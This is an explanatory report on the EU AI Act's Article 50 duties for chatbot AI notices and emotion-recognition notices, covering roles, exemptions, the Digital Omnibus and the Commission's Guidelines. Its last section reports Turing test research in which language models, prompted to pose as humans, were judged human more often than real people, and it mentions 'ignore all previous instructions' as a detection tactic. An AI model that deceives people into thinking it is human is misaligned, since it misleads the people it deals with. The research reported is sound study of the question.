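# The EU rule that chatbots must say they are AI, and the matching notice for emotion recognition and biometric categorisation

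## What Article 50 requires and since when

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required makers of chatbots, voice assistants and similar systems to build them so that people learn they are dealing with a machine. Since the same date, organisations that use AI to read people's emotions, or to sort people into groups by face, voice or other bodily traits, have had to tell those people that the system is running. The article's two other duties concern AI-generated content such as deepfakes.

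The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. As a regulation, it binds companies and authorities in every member state without the need for national versions. Its method comes from product safety law, under which toys, lifts and medical devices must meet set conditions before a manufacturer may sell them in the Union. AI systems must likewise meet conditions before sale, and these become stricter as the possible harm increases.

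### Risk classes that overlap

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has published official guidance on Article 50, the *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) (the Guidelines). Like most introductions to the Act, the Guidelines describe four classes of risk. The Act bans the practices in the top class, such as inferring the emotions of employees or pupils for anything other than medical or safety reasons. The second class is high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, which companies may sell only if the systems meet requirements such as those on data quality and human oversight. The third class is systems that pose "transparency risks", for which Article 50 requires notices. The Act imposes almost no duties on all other systems, such as spam filters and most video games.

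The classes in this picture can overlap. Article 50 covers both a chatbot that interviews job applicants, which will usually count as high-risk too, and one that suggests recipes, which is not high-risk. The reason, given in recital 132 (one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles), is that systems that talk to people can impersonate or deceive whether or not they are dangerous in other ways.

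A notice does not make a system lawful. An employer who uses a camera to read the emotions of staff breaks the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work, even if signs tell staff about the system. The European Commission says that complying with Article 50 does not show that a system complies with the rest of the Act. If a high-risk system makes decisions about people, or helps to make them, Article 26(11) also requires the organisation using it to tell those people that it is being used in this way. This is different from telling people that they are talking to an AI, but the Commission accepts a single message that covers both.

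### Who owes what to whom

The Act divides responsibility between two roles. A provider is a person, company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market or into service under its own name or trademark. This applies even if the provider charges nothing or is based outside the EU.

A deployer is a person, company or public body that uses an AI system under its own authority. Someone who uses one for purely personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer, so a father who makes a deepfake of his children for a Christmas card does not have to label it.

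One organisation can be both provider and deployer, for example when a ministry develops a chatbot and runs it on its own website. The two roles are harder to tell apart when a company retrains or rebrands somebody else's system. Article 50 gives each role two duties.

| Paragraph | Who owes it | What they owe | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Provider | An AI notice: the system must be built so that people learn they are interacting with an AI | People who interact directly with the system |
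| 50(2) | Provider | Machine-readable marks in synthetic audio, images, video and text, so that tools can detect their origin | People exposed to the content |
| 50(3) | Deployer | An exposure notice: word that an emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system is operating | People exposed to the system |
| 50(4) | Deployer | A visible or audible label on deepfakes, and on AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility | The audience |

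Paragraphs 1 and 3 are the subject here, along with paragraph 5, the common rule that the information must be clear, distinguishable and accessible and must come at the latest with the first interaction or exposure. (One answer in the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of frequently asked questions, places the chatbot duty in paragraph 2. That is a slip, and a later answer on the same page has the right number.)

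EdLaw's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces the consolidated text of Article 50. Under paragraph 1, providers must build any AI system meant to interact directly with people so that "the natural persons concerned" learn they are dealing with AI (a natural person is a human being, as opposed to a company). This duty does not apply where the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. Under paragraph 3, deployers of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation systems "shall inform the natural persons exposed thereto of the operation of the system". Both paragraphs exempt systems that the law allows the authorities to use against crime, but callers to a public hotline for reporting offences must still be told when they are dealing with AI.

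Paragraph 1 regulates the chatbot as a product, so the provider must build in the notice, which is then included wherever a shop or bank installs the chatbot. Paragraph 3 instead regulates how a system is used. Whoever installs an emotion-reading camera must inform people, because its maker cannot know where it will be used.

Several paragraphs of Article 50 can apply to one service at once. For example, a call centre might buy a voice bot to answer the phone and separately run software that infers from callers' voices how angry they are. The bot's provider must ensure callers are told they are talking to an AI, and the call centre must tell them that emotion recognition is in use. The European Commission gives a similar example of a chatbot that produces images in conversation. Its provider falls under both paragraphs 1 and 2, and if the images are deepfakes, paragraph 4 may also apply to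 the deployer.

### What the notices are for

Recital 132 names two dangers, impersonation and deception. The European Commission says that people who know they are dealing with an AI can also make informed decisions about what it tells them, avoid relying on it too much, and "calibrate their trust". This means matching their trust to the system's reliability, so that they don't dismiss a sound answer because a machine gave it or follow a bad one because its tone is warm and human. The Commission also hopes that Article 50 as a whole will reduce fraud, manipulation at scale, and damage to democratic processes.

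These aims have to be tested very differently. A notice ends a deception about who is speaking as soon as the person reads and believes it. Checking whether that person then trusts the answers to the right degree requires looking at how they behave, and a provider could comply fully with paragraph 1 even if users trust the answers too much or too little.

Paragraph 3 is meant to protect privacy. Chatbot users at least know they are in a conversation, but people may have no sign that a camera is estimating their mood or age. If they are told, they can walk away, object, or ask what happens to the data. According to the European Commission, paragraph 3 requires the deployer to tell people that the system is operating, but not what it is for. Data protection law, which applies alongside the Act, requires more.

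### From the 2021 proposal to August 2026

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Article 52 of that proposal already contained the chatbot notice and the notice for emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. The wording was close to today's, except that the proposal used the term "users" for what the Act now calls "deployers".

During the negotiations, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, confined the chatbot duty to systems that interact "directly" with people. They also tied the exception for obvious cases to what would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person, where the proposal had referred only to the circumstances and context of use. They added a duty to mark synthetic content in machine-readable form. Article 52 of the proposal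 became Article 50 of the Act. They adopted the Act in 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August of that year, with Article 50 due to apply two years later.

The European Commission issued guidance near the end of those two years. It published the *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026) on 8 May and took comments until 3 June. The final text came out on 20 July, so a company that had waited for it had thirteen days to redesign a product before the duties began to apply.

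### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), now Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the Act. It is dated 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, six days before Article 50 did. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes it as the first formal set of amendments since the Act's adoption.

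Its main purpose was to allow more time to prepare for the high-risk rules. The technical standards companies needed were late, and so was the setting up of many of the national authorities that would supervise them. The legislators therefore moved the high-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

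The Omnibus changed only paragraph 7 of Article 50, on codes of practice. In another article, it gave providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 four more months, until 2 December, to start marking their output under paragraph 2. It changed neither the AI notice nor the exposure notice, and it gave existing systems no extra time for either. According to the European Commission, the provider of a chatbot that also generates text or images could use the extra months for the marking, but had to have the AI notice in place by 2 August. *EU AI Act transparency real world examples*, a client note from the law firm CMS, likewise treats everything in Article 50 outside that grace period as in force since 2 August.

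The Omnibus delayed neither duty. The common belief that "the AI Act was delayed" arose because it postponed the high-risk rules, the most laborious part of the Act. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, calls the phrase misleading and points out that the Omnibus also added two bans, which apply from 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that produce intimate images of real people without their consent and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament and Council did weaken one duty already in force. Since February 2025 the Act had required companies to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, and now it requires them only to take measures that support it. The guide's statement that the Omnibus rolled back nothing already in force is therefore slightly too strong.

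The postponement affects paragraph 3 indirectly. Annex III covers emotion recognition and much biometric categorisation, so the high-risk requirements for those systems, including accuracy and human oversight, now start in December 2027. The exposure notice has applied since August 2026. For the sixteen months between, a shop may have to tell customers that software is analysing their faces while the Act does not yet require the software's maker to show that it is accurate. The gap will last longer for some systems, because the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market in December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Article 50 has no such exemption for older systems.

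### How much weight the Guidelines carry

Article 50 does not define its hardest words, including "directly" and "obvious". The Guidelines try to clarify them over some fifty pages, with many examples, and most practical advice on the article now relies on them. The European Commission acknowledges in the opening paragraphs that the Guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider can therefore still lose in court after following the Guidelines exactly, and departing from them is not in itself illegal.

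The Commission's guidelines matter in practice because the supervisors who can impose fines will use them. One of those supervisors, the AI Office, is part of the Commission. Under the Act, member states must also take Commission guidelines into account when they put their penalty rules into effect. A company that departs from the guidelines should therefore expect to explain why. The Commission presents them as a first interpretation and may amend or withdraw them in the light of experience or court rulings.

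On 20 July the Commission approved only the content of the Guidelines, because the translations were not ready. The accompanying decision, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), said that formal adoption would follow once all language versions existed, and that the Guidelines would be applicable "only from that moment". That has since happened. The download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), offered the text in 23 languages when the Commission last updated it on 5 November. The EU's Official Journal published the Guidelines on 12 November under the number C/2026/6005, according to InfoEUROPA's *Transparencia sistemas de IA en Europa* (2026), a notice from the University of Valencia's European documentation centre. For about three months,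 the duties had therefore bound companies while the official guidance on them was formally not yet applicable. This made little practical difference, since everyone could read the English text from July and the Guidelines would not have been binding anyway.

### A code of practice for content only

A voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content accompanies the Guidelines. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, have judged it adequate. For companies that sign the Code, supervisors will focus on whether they follow it. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply, for example by analysing how their measures differ from the Code's, and can expect more requests for information.

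The Code covers the marking and labelling of content under paragraphs 2 and 4, and paragraph 5 so far as it concerns them. No code covers the AI notice or the exposure notice. In the version that the European Parliament and Council adopted in July, paragraph 7 requires the Commission to encourage codes on detecting, marking and labelling content, but not on these notices. The Commission leaves providers and deployers to choose adequate measures for the two notices themselves, taking the Guidelines into account. A chatbot company that has signed the Code still has to work out how to tell people that they are talking to an AI.

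## Which systems and which companies the chatbot rule covers

Paragraph 1 of Article 50 applies to AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons". In paragraph 30 of the Guidelines, the European Commission breaks this phrase into four conditions. The system must qualify as an AI system, it must be intended to interact, the interaction must be direct, and the other party must be human. A system that fails any of these needs no AI notice. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, gives companies the same four conditions in *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*.

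### An AI system

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The inference requirement is the important one for chatbots. A support bot built on a large language model (software trained on vast amounts of text to write its own) meets it because the bot works out each answer from the customer's question. An automatic out-of-office email does not, since everyone receives the same prepared text.

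The European Commission excludes "rule-based quick message answers", which include the replies of a simple menu bot. For example, a parcel company's website might open a chat window in which "Laura" offers three buttons, each leading to a fixed text. The company needs no AI notice, even if some customers think Laura is a person.

Some rule-based systems still count as AI under the Act. Recital 12 includes logic- and knowledge-based approaches among the techniques of AI. The European Commission says on its AI Act Service Desk, a help site for companies, that these include expert systems, which draw conclusions from rules and facts that human specialists wrote down. A bot that chains dozens of such rules together to work out which benefits a caller can claim could therefore be an AI system, even though it has learned nothing from data.

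The parcel company might also let customers type freely and use a trained classifier to choose the best of fifty replies that people wrote in advance. The software infers which reply fits, so this version of Laura is probably an AI system. The Commission does not discuss this design in the Guidelines. For the general definition, it refers companies to its earlier *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025).

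### Intended to interact

The European Commission defines interaction as a two-way exchange with "a genuine conversational or responsive character". People must be able to provide input through text, speech or physical actions, and the system must be able to respond in context. The exchange can be a single question and answer, and the system can start it. The response can also be a movement, so a robotic pet that reacts to stroking qualifies. A camera that unlocks an office door when it recognises a face does not qualify, because it only collects data. The Commission also excludes spam filters, which at most take one-time feedback from the user.

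The boundary is hard to draw for tools that respond once. The Commission includes a single question and answer but excludes translation tools and "single-turn route-planning tools", which seem similar because they also take a person's input and return something fitted to it. The most likely explanation is that a route planner performs an operation for its user and nobody would think of it as the other party to a conversation.

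Search engines are becoming harder to exclude from the chatbot rule. The Commission excludes AI search that retrieves information "without generating or modifying content". A search engine that writes its own answer above the links doesn't qualify for that exclusion, and if it also takes follow-up questions, it is hard to distinguish from a chatbot.

The Commission lists systems that the rule covers and systems that it does not, and several systems on one list closely resemble systems on the other. The Commission does not give a reason for each item, so the reasons in the last column come from applying the four conditions.

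| Inside the rule | Outside the rule | Likely reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Voice assistant | Transcription or translation tool | The tool converts what people say but does not answer them |
| Customer support chatbot | Search tool that only retrieves existing content | The search tool adds nothing of its own |
| AI companion, or a bot on a social network | Recommender system, which selects posts or products to show | People see the selection but have no exchange with the system |
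| Coding agent that can interact with people | Auto-completion of text or code | Auto-completion continues what the user is writing |
| Hotline for reporting fraud | Back-office software that supports decisions | The user sees a result but cannot interact with the software |
| Humanoid robot, or "cobot" that works beside people | Assembly robot in a closed industrial setting | Nobody deals with the assembly robot |

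Even if the rule covers a system, its provider may not need to give a notice when it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI, as with some coding assistants sold only to professional developers.

### Direct interaction

The rule covers only AI that communicates directly with a person, such as a voice bot that answers an insurer's phone. It does not cover software that suggests answers on a screen while an employee talks to the caller, because the caller's conversation is with the employee.

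*EU AI Act Update*, a briefing by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, summarises the condition of direct interaction as "real-time or near real-time interaction". The European Commission wrote only that direct interaction "typically" involves this, and it lists email as a possible channel. The rule therefore probably covers a bot that answers complaints by email an hour after they arrive.

The Commission makes an exception for AI outputs that humans have "properly reviewed and sent" as the customer's main interlocutors. For example, the insurer does not have to give an AI notice if its software drafts answers to customers' emails and an employee checks each draft against the policy, corrects it and sends it.

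Suppose the same employee clicks "send" on two hundred drafts a day without reading them. The software has in effect answered the customers, so they should learn that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission says that companies should not use the mere possibility of human review to avoid the notice.

The Commission does not say how much reading a proper review requires under paragraph 1. The closest available definition is the one it gives for human review under paragraph 4, a separate duty that covers AI-generated text on matters of public interest. Under that definition, someone with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance, and checking the spelling is not enough.

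It is also unclear who would be at fault for the unread emails. Paragraph 1 requires the provider, not the insurer as deployer, to give the AI notice, but only the insurer controls whether its staff read the drafts. If the vendor designed and sold the software purely as a drafting aid, it would fall outside the rule. The Commission's guidance therefore calls for a notice in this case without settling who must supply it. A cautious vendor could make the software add a notice to any draft sent unopened.

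Some support chats pass between AI and a human. For example, a bot takes the customer's details, an employee arranges the refund, and the bot returns to ask whether anything else is wrong. For services that mix the two, the Commission requires disclosure for the outputs that AI generated, so the employee's messages need no notice. But when the bot returns, the customer may think the employee is still typing, so the notice at the start of the chat may no longer be enough. For voice systems, the Commission suggests reminders after interruptions or when the AI's role changes. Article 50 does not require the company to announce the employee, but without some sign of the handover the customer cannot tell which messages came from the AI.

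### Natural persons

The rule protects professionals as well as consumers. A doctor who questions a diagnostic chatbot is a natural person, and so is an assistant who uses it on the doctor's behalf. The rule does not cover a warehouse system that sends orders to a supplier's sales software if no human is meant to receive the messages. The European Commission also excludes virtual environments in which the AI has no direct contact with people. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings, can switch between dealing with software and dealing with people, and the Commission has special guidance for them.

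### Who owes the AI notice

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 50* makes providers alone responsible for the AI notice, but much popular advice tells every website owner that they are legally responsible for it. TIC's en la Web's *Tu chatbot de atención al cliente ya incumple la ley* (2026), a post on a Spanish web-industry blog, tells agencies and small businesses that Article 50 is about them, as the deployers who put the chat widget on the page. It concedes that the duty falls mainly on whoever designs the system, but then says that website owners breach their own duties under the article if they deploy a chatbot without a visible notice. Paragraph 1 does not support that claim. Sensbot's *EU AI Act Article 50*, a chatbot vendor's guide for online shops, correctly places the obligation on the company that built the system, not the merchant who installed it.

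The blog's advice to check that the first screen identifies the bot as AI is still sensible, because website owners can often undo the disclosure the provider has built in. The vendor ChatLab accepts that it is the provider and puts an AI label in the chat header by default. But it points out that the business running the bot chooses its name, tagline and welcome message, which affect the disclosure visitors see.

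The European Commission does not settle who is responsible if a shop deletes the label. It expects the provider to ensure that people are informed throughout the system's life, whoever deploys it, but only for the system "as placed on the market or put into service by that provider". A vendor could argue from those words that it is not responsible for a version from which the shop has removed the label. A supervisor could reply that the vendor should not have made the label so easy to remove.

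Other laws could also apply to the shop. Article 50(6) leaves intact any other transparency duties that EU or national law imposes on deployers, and EU consumer law prohibits businesses from misleading customers about the main characteristics of a product or service.

### A shop's chatbot in three versions

The more a business rebrands or modifies a chatbot, the harder it is to tell who the provider is. If a shoe shop embeds a vendor's support chatbot in its website unchanged and under the vendor's name, the vendor is the provider and the shop is the deployer. The European Commission gives a similar example, in which a company that offers a chatbot under its own name remains the provider when professional customers integrate it into their existing processes without having to modify it.

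The shop then renames the bot "Marta" and replaces the vendor's logo with its own, but changes nothing else. Businesses call this white-labelling, and advisers disagree on how to treat it. Opper's *EU AI Act Article 50*, a software vendor's guide, gives a short test, "whose name is on it", which would make the shop the provider. The law firm ICTLC warns that the line between those who develop, distribute and integrate AI can be blurry, especially for white-label products.

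However, the Act's definition also requires a provider to have developed the system or had it developed. The shop has put Marta into service under its own name, but it bought Marta as a finished product. Conventus Law's *Taking The EU AI Act To Practice*, an article by Oliver Belitz of the law firm Bird & Bird, treats development as the decisive element. Belitz was writing about the duty to mark AI-generated content, but the same definition of provider applies to the chatbot notice. In his view, a company that only puts a thin interface over someone else's finished system is a deployer, because an interface infers nothing and is not itself an AI system.

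The Act's rule on rebranding supports this reading. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company that puts its name on a high-risk system already on the market becomes the provider of that system. Mishcon de Reya's *Thinking of affixing your logo to an AI system* (2026), a law firm's note on white-labelling, stresses that this applies only to high-risk systems. If a new name were always enough to make a company the provider, the legislators would hardly have needed a separate rule for high-risk systems. An ordinary shoe-shop chatbot is not high-risk, so the vendor most likely remains Marta's provider.

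The Commission's Guidelines contain no example of a company that rebrands a chatbot without modifying it, so some doubt remains. The answer would also change if the shop had ordered Marta from a software studio to its own specification. The shop would then have had the system developed, and would become the provider by putting it into service under its own name.

In the third version, the shop retrains the vendor's bot on ten years of customer correspondence and launches it as Marta. The Commission says that a company becomes the provider of a new system if it modifies an existing one, "e.g. with new training data", and puts the result into service under its own name. Its example concerns a generative system, a category that includes most current chatbots. The shop must therefore ensure that the new version carries an AI notice, while the vendor remains responsible for the original. Under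 the high-risk rule in Article 25, by contrast, the original provider stops counting as the provider of the system that someone else has taken over.

"Its own data" can also mean documents that the bot looks up when it answers, such as a shop's returns policy and size charts. Many shops upload only these, and nobody retrains the model. If the vendor designed the product to work this way, the shop is using it as intended. The Commission's example does not clearly cover this case, but the shop probably remains a deployer.

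In *AI Act Chatbot*, RTR, Austria's regulator for broadcasting and telecommunications, describes building a chatbot around an existing language model, Mistral Small 3, which it left unchanged. The regulator built software that searches the text of the AI Act and RTR's own publications for relevant passages and sends them to the model with the user's question. It also added an interface and put the chatbot on its website. RTR concluded that it was both provider and deployer of the chatbot, but not the provider of the underlying model.

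RTR started with a model and built the chatbot itself, whereas the shop bought a working chatbot and filled it with documents. Most businesses are somewhere in between. Belitz says in the Conventus Law article that the answer then depends on whether the company has developed a distinct AI system or only an interface to someone else's. He thinks a company is likely to be the provider if it builds a workflow with its own purpose, adds safeguards and a search through internal documents, and uses an outside model for only one step.

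A shop that retrains a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) for its chatbot could be the provider of the chatbot without being the provider of the modified model, because the Act treats the chatbot as a system and the model as one of its components. According to the European Commission, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough indicator, the modification would have to use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A shop's retraining would almost never use that much.

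Further guidance may not remove the doubt. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported that the AI Office was preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain and on substantial modifications, but those guidelines are for high-risk systems. In the meantime, the shop can avoid most of the risk by keeping a visible AI notice in all three versions, whoever is legally required to provide it.

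### Bots that companies build for themselves

A company that develops a chatbot and runs it under its own name is its provider even if only its own staff use it, as Belitz notes in the Conventus Law article. A bank that builds an assistant to answer its employees' questions about holiday leave is therefore a provider. Under the exception for obvious cases, the bank may not need to give a notice if its staff have proper training and know that the assistant is an AI, but it is still a provider.

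### Companies outside the EU

The rule also binds providers based outside the EU, so a Californian company that offers a companion app to customers in Spain must give the AI notice just as a company in Madrid would. The Act also applies to a provider outside the EU if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union", according to *Article 2*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online copy of the article on the Act's scope.

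Read literally, these words could cover almost any chatbot on the internet. For example, a woman in Munich who asks a New Zealand bus company's chatbot about timetables is using its output in the Union. Under the European Commission's narrower reading, "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised" use in the EU should not by itself trigger the duty if the provider has not put the system on the EU market or into service there. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) lists the guidance on territorial reach among the key additions to the May draft.

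One enquiry from Munich is probably incidental. The bus company would have a weaker case if it offered the bot in German and advertised to German tourists, because it would then foresee and even invite use in the EU. The Commission also qualifies its assurance by saying that supervisors may still treat the outputs of such systems as non-compliant, but it does not explain how they could do so when the provider owes no notice.

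### Open-source systems and bare models

The Act generally exempts AI systems that developers release under free and open-source licences, which let anyone use, change and pass on the software. That exemption does not extend to systems that Article 50 covers, so an open-source chatbot still needs an AI notice. RTR published the entire code of its own chatbot under an open-source licence and found that the exemption did not apply.

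The European Commission excludes open-source components that are not themselves AI systems, such as datasets, software tools and models. A programmer who publishes code for displaying chat messages therefore does not have to give an AI notice, but one who publishes a complete chatbot under their own name may have to, even if it is free. The exclusion for purely personal, non-professional activity covers only deployers, so it would not exempt the programmer as the chatbot's publisher. The programmer's best argument may be that a hobby project was never placed on the market, which the Act defines as supply in the course of a commercial activity.

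Article 50 does not cover a model, open-source or not, until someone turns it into an AI system. Under Recital 97 of the Act, this requires further components, such as a user interface. A company that supplies only a language model therefore does not have to provide the AI notice, but a company that builds a chatbot on that model does. If one company supplies both, the Commission lets it implement the notice measures in the model itself. It could, for example, train the model to answer truthfully when someone asks whether it is human.

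The Commission encourages other model makers to do the same voluntarily, because it would make compliance easier for the companies that build on their models. Makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must reduce the risks those models pose, and such measures can also count towards that duty. The Act presumes that the models trained with the most computing power fall into this category.

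### Research

The Act does not apply to AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The European Commission gives the example of researchers who build a talking AI to test whether people can tell it from a human. The researchers do not have to tell participants that they are speaking to an AI, which would give away the answer, but they must still follow data protection law and ethical standards for research. If anyone also uses the system for another purpose, such as answering a university's admissions line, the notice is mandatory for that use.

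A separate exemption covers research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Engineers can try out an unlabelled voice bot on one another in the laboratory. A retailer that puts the bot on its real customer line for a month, to see whether people buy more when they think they are talking to a human, cannot use this exemption. The retailer is also unlikely to qualify for the scientific exemption, because it is using the bot to sell things as well as to study its customers.

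The exemption for scientific research less clearly applies when a psychologist runs such an experiment with an ordinary commercial chatbot, because its maker did not develop it specifically for research. The maker must have built in an AI notice, which could spoil the experiment. If the psychologist hides the notice, paragraph 1 places no duty on them because they are only a deployer. This raises the same question of who is responsible for the missing notice as when the shop deletes its label.

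## When it is obvious that one is talking to an AI

A system that meets all four conditions needs no AI notice if the use of AI is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. Under Article 50(1), in the consolidated text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, this depends on "the circumstances and the context of use". The Commission says a provider that relies on this exception must be able to show that it applies.

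### The average consumer

The imaginary person in this rule comes from EU consumer law, where courts call them the "average consumer". To decide whether an advertisement is misleading, a court asks how a typical buyer would react to it, even if it fooled the customer who complained. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, trace the idea to a 1979 judgment in which the Court of Justice preferred informing consumers to prohibiting commercial practices. EU legislators later adopted the standard in *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), which bans unfair commercial practices.

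The case that Hinrichs and De Hert discuss concerned how rational the average consumer must be. When customers of Compass Banca, an Italian bank, signed a loan contract, the bank also gave them an insurance contract covering risks unrelated to the loan. The Italian competition authority fined the bank €4.7 million, arguing that many customers thought the two contracts were a single package. An Italian court then asked the Court of Justice whether the average-consumer standard should reflect research on irrational decisions. In November 2024 the Court kept the standard but accepted that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions. Authorities must still establish that a bias materially distorted behaviour in the particular situation.

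The average consumer is therefore neither perfectly rational nor "very credulous or naïve". They know what one can reasonably expect people to know, and their attention varies with what they are buying. The Court has also acknowledged that the pictures on a package may mislead people even when the package lists the ingredients. A photograph of a smiling employee beside a chat window could mislead customers in a similar way.

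According to the directive's recitals, the test is "not a statistical test". Judges decide for themselves how the average consumer would typically react, although they may consider surveys and experiments. A provider therefore could not win simply by showing that, say, 80% of users had recognised its chatbot as AI.

### From the audience to "almost no doubt"

The European Commission tells providers to begin with the audience, which includes everyone reasonably likely to use the system as well as the intended users. Suppose a company sells accountancy firms a chatbot that answers questions about tax law. If the firms' clients can also open the chatbot on a public website, and the company could have foreseen this, it must count them too.

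The provider then considers how well-informed, observant and circumspect the average member of that audience is, taking into account digital literacy, language and culture. Accountants who use the tool every day will know what it is. The clients may include older people and people with disabilities, and the Commission expects less of the average member of such a mixed audience.

Finally, the provider asks whether this average person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. Visible mechanical parts make this more obvious with a robot, while a close resemblance to a living creature makes it less obvious. For a chatbot or voice assistant, the relevant features include its writing style, how robotic or natural its voice sounds, whether it has a human profile picture and whether it can personalise answers. The Commission limits the exception to cases where the average person has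 "almost no doubt". The exception might therefore cover the tax chatbot when its users are accountants, but not when they are the accountants' clients.

The European Commission's examples of obvious AI include coding assistants for professional developers, who have no reason to expect a human, and in-house assistants for trained staff. The Commission also lists diagnostic systems for trained health professionals, AI that only helps operate a home appliance, and AI characters in a single-player video game.

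In all these examples, the setting makes it obvious that the system is an AI. The developer has opened a programming tool, the employee has had training, and no other human can join the game. How human the system sounds matters much less, so a game character with a warm and natural voice can still obviously be an AI.

The setting gives people fewer clues in the Commission's examples of AI that is not obvious. A customer who gets a fluent reply from a help desk could be dealing with a person or an AI, since help desks have long employed humans. Realistic avatars in virtual reality can also leave people unsure, especially children and older people. The third example is a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal. Whoever buys one knows it is a robot, but a care home resident who is given it to hold might not.

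### What changed between May and July

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*, published for comment in May, contained a broader exception than the final text.

| Point | May draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| AI characters in video games | Exempt in any game | Exempt only in single-player games where clearly no other human can take part and the AI is obvious to all users |
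| General approach | No instruction to read the exception narrowly | A narrow reading, because the exception takes protection away from people |
| Remaining doubt | No specific limit | "Almost no doubt" |
| Vulnerable people in the audience | Providers should expect less of the average member | The same, but providers also cannot use the exception if the AI is less obvious to vulnerable people |
| Trained staff and home appliances | Not among the examples | Exempt under certain conditions |

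The change for games follows from the Commission's stricter approach. In a multiplayer online game, a stranger who proposes an alliance could be a human or an AI character. A studio that had relied on the draft for such a game now had to add a notice or find other evidence that its characters were obviously artificial.

### A famous chatbot

The Guidelines do not settle whether the duty to disclose applies when a member of the public opens a well-known general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT in its own app. The argument for an exemption is that people choose this product because it is an AI. They have usually looked for it by name and do not expect an employee to be typing the answers, so they are more like the developer with a coding assistant than the customer at a help desk.

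*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes an audit in which a company checked its own chatbot against Article 50(1). The auditors counted the feature's name, which echoed that of a well-known chatbot, as one of three existing disclosures. The other two were a common AI icon and an opening message that the AI could make mistakes. The company concluded that the product needed no changes.

The case against exempting the app is that anyone can open it. A child may use it on a parent's tablet, and a relative may set it up for an older person who has never heard of it. The European Commission rules out the exemption for publicly accessible systems if it is less obvious to such users that they are talking to an AI. It adds that people who know chatbots exist may still fail to recognise one.

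The case for an exemption is stronger on the Act's wording alone, because few reasonably well-informed people who open ChatGPT think a human is answering. A supervisor who follows the Guidelines would probably require a notice anyway. The provider can avoid the dispute by displaying one. Consumer law may also require it to disclose that the chatbot is an AI before selling a subscription, even if this is obvious.

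### Can people tell the difference?

The European Commission reads the exception narrowly because it deprives people of protection. The Commission also argues that people find it increasingly hard to tell AI from humans, that knowing AI systems exist is different from recognising one, and that the public includes vulnerable people.

Researchers have used versions of the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, to study whether people can tell an AI from a human. Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers for *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. In each round, one participant exchanged messages with a human and an AI at the same time and had up to five minutes to decide which was the human. In a later experiment, 205 other online workers had fifteen minutes.

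The researchers gave some of the AI systems a persona, instructing them to write like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They gave the other language models only some background information and an instruction to convince the participant that they were human. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table shows how often participants chose the AI as the human. Random guessing would give 50%.

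| System | Persona | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | Yes | Not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | Not tested |
| ELIZA | No | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% | Not tested |

When GPT-4.5 was given a persona, participants judged it to be human more often than they did the actual humans. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's announcement of the study, Jones said it was relatively easy to prompt such models to be indistinguishable from people. When GPT-4.5 and LLaMa had no persona, participants correctly identified the human in a little under two thirds of the rounds.

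Most companies do not tell their support bots to pose as a teenager who uses slang, so the results without a persona are closer to ordinary customer service. Even in those results, there was far more than "almost no doubt" about which partner was the machine. Participants also had an advantage over customers, because they knew that one of their two partners was a machine and were trying to identify it. Their most accurate tactics were to write something bizarre or to tell the other party to ignore all previous instructions, which few people would try in a customer service chat.

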